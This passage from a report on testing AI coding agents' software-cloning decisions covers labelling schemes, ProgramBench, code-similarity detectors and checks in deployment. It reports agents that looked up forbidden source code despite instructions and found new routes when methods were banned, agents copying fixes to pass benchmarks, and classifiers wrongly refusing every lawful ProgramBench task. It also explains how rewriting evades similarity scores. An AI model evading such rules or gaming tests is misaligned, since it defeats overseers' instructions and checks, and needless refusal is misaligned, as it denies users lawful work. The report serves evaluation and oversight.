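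When the lawyers disagree about a request, the law may be unclear. The tester could leave those requests out of the score and check separately whether the agent warns the user about the uncertainty. Lawyers can label a request only for the countries whose law they know, so a pair of requests about decompilation might need one answer for France and another for the United States.

A provider's own policy is the easiest source of labels, and it is what the provider most wants its agent to follow. But a test based on the policy can't show that the policy is good. An agent that applied Anthropic's October rule literally might have got full marks while refusing projects that Anthropic thought the agent should have built.

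### The same pairs under the four views

Lawyers can say what is lawful, but the four views differ on what an agent should do within the law. The table shows the labels that four pairs would get under each view, assuming that the provider applies the no-recreation view to all software and that nothing else in the request is suspicious.

| The two requests | Function is free | Clean process | No recreation | User decides |
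|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreate a game with new art and levels, for its owner or for a fan | Build both | Build both | Build for the owner only | Build both |
| Rebuild Tallybook from a licensed running copy, or from stolen source code | Build from the running copy; the view doesn't settle the other | Build from the running copy only | Decline both | Build from the running copy only |
| Offer Tallybook's features under a new name, or under a confusingly similar one | Build, but ask for a different name if it is similar | Build under the new name; the view doesn't settle the other | Decline both | Build both |
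| Write a program that reads Tallybook's files, or one that replaces Tallybook | Build both | Build both | Build the file reader only | Build both |

A pair is still useful when both requests have the same label. If an agent accepts one and declines the other, it is reacting to a difference that is irrelevant under the view.

An agent's score can depend more on the choice of labels than on the agent. Someone who holds the user-decides view would label almost every request "build", so an agent that accepted everything would score very well. The same agent would score terribly under the no-recreation labels. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore say which labels they used, and ideally report results under several sets. Requests involving stolen source code are a good first test, because an agent has no reason to help with them under any of the four views.

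### Whether the agent asks

To test whether an agent asks for missing facts, the tester leaves out of the request the fact that determines what the agent should do. A second model plays the user and reveals the fact only if the agent asks. The tester runs each request twice with the same opening message. If asked, the user says in one run that they bought the program and in the other that they took its source code from an employer. An agent that never asks, or that asks and ignores the answer, will do the same thing both times.

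The test also needs requests where no answer to a clarifying question would change what the agent should do, such as a shop owner's request for an invoicing program described from memory. Otherwise an agent could do well by asking questions before every job. The tester should report how often the agent asked a necessary question and how many unnecessary ones it asked.

Sometimes the agent can look up the fact it needs, as in *Copyright-Bench*. In one variation, Hui and colleagues removed the copyright notices, and many models then chose commercial photographs more often. The sensible response would have been to ask the user, but the agents had no tool for that. A test of cloning decisions should include one, because asking is often the right first step.

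The simulated user can also lie, as the real one might in request 7. No question will expose a consistent liar, so a fair test can't require the agent to detect every false claim. The test can check whether the agent, before reusing the artwork or the name, asks for evidence that a real owner could easily supply, such as a code posted on the product's website.

### ProgramBench

The best evidence on whether agents keep to permitted sources comes from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built mainly by researchers at Meta and Stanford. The agent has to rebuild 200 open-source programs, working from each program's documentation and an executable that it can run but not read. The programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts video. The agent has no internet connection and never sees the benchmark's nearly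 249,000 tests.

In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried rebuilt a single program perfectly. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Later scores report the share of tests passed, which is a more lenient measure. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) reached an average of 71.5% with GPT-5.5 by adding a controller that reviews progress and decides what to do next. The same model scored 58.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi gives higher figures of 84 to 93% for Claude Mythos 5 and 79 to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures come from a different set-up, since Dahal and colleagues measured 65.5% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

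*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that several agents together do better than one but cost three to seven times as much. Most of the benefit came from having helpers study the original before any agent wrote code. This favours the clean-process view, which already requires a separate reader.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company's classifiers blocked every ProgramBench task, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. These classifiers are separate programs that screen each prompt to block dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking. Studying an open-source program by running it is about the most clearly lawful kind of cloning, so most people would call this a wrongful refusal rate of 100%. The classifiers probably blocked the tasks because the instructions describe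 the job as reverse engineering a compiled program.

A tester has to record whether the model or a filter refused a prompt. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the blocked prompts, and Claude Code noted the switch only in a separate log entry. The score also depends on how the tester counts tasks where a substitute model stepped in. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 85% on one coding test with help from substitutes, but 79% if those tasks counted as failures.

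### What agents did with an open internet connection

Before settling on a sealed environment, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access and told them not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges then read the record of each run, and the researchers flagged a run for cheating if at least five judges found a violation. They flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 1% for GPT-5 mini, a much weaker model.

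Source-code lookup accounted for 79 to 95% of the flagged runs by the three stronger models. Some agents copied the project straight from GitHub. Others installed it with a package manager, which downloads software components, and read the saved code. When the researchers banned particular methods, the more capable models found others.

Newer models seem to have the same habit. Snorkel AI's *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS*, which ranks models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reports that agents in one benchmark consistently copied fixes from newer releases of the software they were repairing. The organisers dropped five tasks from the score.

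The ProgramBench judges were not very reliable. They disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks for each of the three stronger models. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two judges, was 0.57 across all four models. For GPT-5 mini, kappa was only 0.16 even though the judges disagreed on 16% of its tasks, because almost all of its runs were clean and the judges would have agreed on most of them by chance.

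Many of the disagreements were about what the rules meant. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the saved source code of several standard libraries that handlr uses. Five judges called this source-code lookup. Four thought it was fine, because the libraries were public and written by other people, and the agent had never opened handlr's own code. In another run, the agent read a project's public documentation online, and four of the nine judges objected.

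More judges wouldn't fix this, so the provider has to decide in advance whether such components and websites are allowed and put the answer in the list of sources. Software can then compare the agent's log with the list, leaving only the unclear cases for a judge. Yang and colleagues chose the simplest solution and cut off internet access. A provider can do the same for the agent that writes a clone, but not always for the one that studies the original.

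A tester can also plant a fake "leaked" copy of Tallybook's source code in the folder, with a few harmless oddities, such as rounding sales tax in a way the real program never does. If the clone rounds the same way, the agent almost certainly used the file, even if the log is incomplete. A person could check the whole process afterwards if the tester publishes the logs, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* collection does for 15 sets of runs.

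### What a similarity score measures

Without a log, people usually compare the two programs. JPlag, the plagiarism detector that Blanchard used on chardet, turns each program into a sequence of tokens, which stand for elements such as "assignment" or "function call". This removes names, comments and layout, so "total = price × quantity" and "sum = cost × number" produce the same tokens. JPlag then finds runs of tokens that occur in both programs, ignoring very short ones, and reports how much of the code they cover. A similar tool, MOSS, compares selected short stretches of code.

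Both tools are good at detecting copied homework with renamed variables, but they were not designed to detect a program that someone wrote with a different structure after reading the original.

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an agent with access to the original code can get a low similarity score. They had agents rewrite six open-source Python projects and use a set of tests to repair the results, with no manual edits. In 54 of the runs, the prompt asked for a completely new architecture. Of those rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, a code similarity tool, including six that scored below 5%. Most of the 42 also passed the tests.

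Rewrites of completely different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other in JPlag, so a score in that range can't distinguish a rewrite from unrelated code. Twenty-two of the 54 rewrites scored in that range against their own originals. The chardet score is also in that range, so it is equally consistent with an independent program and with a rewrite by someone who had read the original.

The scores also varied widely between identical runs. Three attempts by the same agent at the same project, a tool for setting up private networks, scored 48%, 2% and 39%. Anyone who wanted a low score could run the agent three times and publish the lowest result. In all 18 combinations of agent and project, at least one of the three attempts scored about 17% or less.

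Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a high score is evidence of copying, but a low score isn't evidence of either copying or independence. They recommend looking at the session's prompts, logs and files instead, as supporters of the clean process have always wanted.

Other clues don't help much yet. The rewrites kept about 54% of the outside libraries that their originals used, compared with 10% for unrelated projects. But programs that one of the researchers wrote independently for the same tasks also used 54% of those libraries, so the overlap doesn't point to copying. Any two programs that swap faces in videos, for example, will need much the same components. This finding is less certain than the one about JPlag, because there was only one independent program per project and the researcher added code after seeing early results.

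Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on a larger scale in *Launder-Bench*, starting from 282 real projects. They tested methods for telling rewrites of a project from independent programs. The best one they could run on the whole benchmark scored a randomly chosen rewrite above a randomly chosen independent program 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Given 20 candidates for a rewrite's source, it ranked the right one first 22% of the time, but the source was also more similar to the rewrite than to independent programs of the same kind in only 1% of cases.

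Hu and colleagues call such rewriting "laundering", though their procedure looks a lot like a clean room. An agent describes what each part of the original does, the researchers hide the source code, and the agent writes a new program from the descriptions. Phoenix did much the same with IBM's BIOS, except that different people wrote the descriptions and the new program. Even a perfect detector would show only that one program was based on another, and a court would still have to decide whether the rewriting was lawful.

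### Comparing interfaces

Someone comparing screens also needs to know how similar two independent products would be. *Copyright-Bench*, for example, matched photographs with CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how alike they are. Every pair it accepted had a similarity above 0.85, although nobody had copied either picture. Two invoicing screens could easily score that high just because both show an invoice.

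The tester should therefore compare Tallybook with both the clone and several independent invoicing programs. Most programs provide screen readers with a list of their buttons and labels, which an agent can extract. Suppose Tallybook's main screen has 40 labels and the clone shares 30 of them. If 23 of those also appear in at least one independent program, a reviewer has only seven left to look at.

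Testing whether buyers would confuse the two products requires asking people. The tester can show one group the clone's screen and another group an unrelated program's screen, both without names, and ask who made the program. The second group is necessary because some people will name the best-known brand whatever they see. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second say Tallybook, the resemblance probably misled about 25% of the first group.

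### Checks on agents in use

Once the agent is working for customers, most requests are likely to be proper, so its wrong refusals can outnumber its right ones. Suppose the better agent from the table receives 1,000 clone requests, of which 20 deserve a refusal. It would wrongly refuse about 118 of the other 980, rightly refuse 16 of the 20 and wrongly help with four. Nearly nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes, even though it got 84% of the requests in the test right.

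A provider can find wrongful refusals with little effort by having people read a random sample of refused conversations. Randomly sampling accepted conversations is much less productive, because a reviewer who reads 100 of them will probably find no wrongful help. It makes more sense to pick out those whose logs contain warning signs, such as a decompiler, a file marked "confidential" or a visit to the original's source code.

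Reviewers need access to the conversations, which some customers won't like. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation under that condition because doing so would have exposed its private questions. A company with trade secrets might object for the same reason. The provider could let such customers keep their own logs and produce them only in a dispute.

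Appeals are another source of information. The provider doesn't have to search for them, and the user often supplies the missing fact, such as a contract. But appeal figures leave out people who give up or switch to another model. Suppose ten of the 134 refused users appeal and eight win. The provider has then granted 80% of the appeals but overturned only 6% of the refusals, when 88% of the refusals were mistakes. A provider can also reduce the number of overturned refusals by making it hard to appeal. The wargame developer in Constantin's report had to get past a support bot first.

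Overturned refusals are most useful when the provider sorts them by cause and changes the rule or filter responsible. Anthropic did something like this for biology when it announced an update to Fable 5's safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives", according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. For refusals to build clones, it could publish how many its staff reviewed, how many they overturned and whether the rate fell after a correction.

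Users don't appeal when an agent wrongly helps them, because they got what they wanted. The maker of the original software has a reason to complain, but may never learn which agent built the copy. Providers could let makers report suspected clones, and could then check those reports against any logs the providers still have. They would have to do this without handing one customer's conversations to a competitor. Some makers would no doubt report lawful rivals, so providers should count only the complaints they uphold.
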